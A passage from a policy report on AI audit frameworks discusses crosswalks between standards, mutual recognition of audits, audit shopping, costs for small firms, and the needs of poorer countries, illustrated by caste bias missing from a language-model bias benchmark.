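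Schiff recommends *crosswalks*, which map the requirements of one framework onto those of another. NIST and Singapore's government published one in 2023 between the NIST framework and Singapore's AI Verify. A company that has already documented its risks for one framework can use the crosswalk to see which requirements of the other it has probably met. A common core would also reduce the number of crosswalks needed. Mapping every pair among ten frameworks would take 45, while mapping each framework onto the core would take only ten, although some detail gets lost when a company goes from one framework to another through the core.

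A crosswalk can also suggest more agreement than there is. Two frameworks may both require a bias test, but one test compares selection rates and the other compares error rates. The drafters should mark whether the same evidence would satisfy both requirements, only part of one, or neither. They also have to update the crosswalk whenever either framework changes.

Regulators can reduce duplicate work further by accepting each other's audits. SB 813 directs California's agency to do this, as far as practicable, when an existing audit satisfies the state's own requirements. Without this condition, companies would have a reason to choose the easiest audit. The Common Criteria countries address this problem by checking one another's certification bodies and limiting which certifications they recognise.

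Companies might also commission several audits and publish only the best result. If a tool had a 50 per cent chance of passing each of three standards, and the results were independent, it would have an 87.5 per cent chance of passing at least one. Medical researchers face a similar temptation, and many have to register clinical trials before they begin. A regulator could require companies to register audits in the same way.

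Duplicate audits burden small firms most because much of an audit's cost does not depend on the client's size. A second audit costing $50,000 would take 5 per cent of revenue at a company with $1 million in sales, but 0.005 per cent at one with $1 billion. Schiff suggests that organisations adopt frameworks in layers, according to their capacity, instead of trying to satisfy all of them at once. This is sensible for voluntary standards. For a compulsory standard, regulators would have to decide which requirements a small firm may postpone, even though its medical tool can injure as many patients as a large firm's.

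### Poorer countries

Poorer countries have good reasons to want their own criteria but the least money to develop them. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. Dias advises developing countries against a one-size-fits-all approach, partly because their risks differ. Fraud by criminal groups is a major concern in Southeast Asia, for example, while Pacific Island countries worry more about AI's effects on the environment.

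Her clearest example is caste discrimination in India. A widely used benchmark for bias in language models covers race, gender, religion and several other characteristics, but not caste, so a model could do well on it and still discriminate by caste. To adapt the benchmark, Indian researchers had to check and change the questions, have people confirm that they suited the Indian context, translate them into seven languages and have human translators check the translations. They also had to develop new measures before they could test any models.

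Testing is also expensive. Access to a commercial model can cost an evaluator thousands of dollars, and according to a study that Dias cites, 75 per cent of the world's clusters of AI chips are in the United States. If a poor country required its own full audit, there might be no local firm able to carry it out, or developers might choose not to sell there. If it accepted foreign audits instead, it would save money but miss problems such as caste bias.

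Dias recommends that countries start with a national assessment of AI risks, choose tools to match, and invest in skills and infrastructure. She also recommends that they share knowledge and resources, including with other developing countries. She wants future work to identify a global baseline of tools and where countries need to adapt them or build new ones. Her advice is therefore compatible with a common core, provided that countries outside the rich world have a say in what it includes.

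Neighbouring countries could, for instance, pay jointly for a profile that covers their languages and the forms of discrimination common in the region. A developer would then need one additional test for the region instead of one for each country. Dias also suggests prioritising audits of organisations, which she considers relatively easy to achieve. These audits require fewer chips and less test data, but they would not have found the caste bias.
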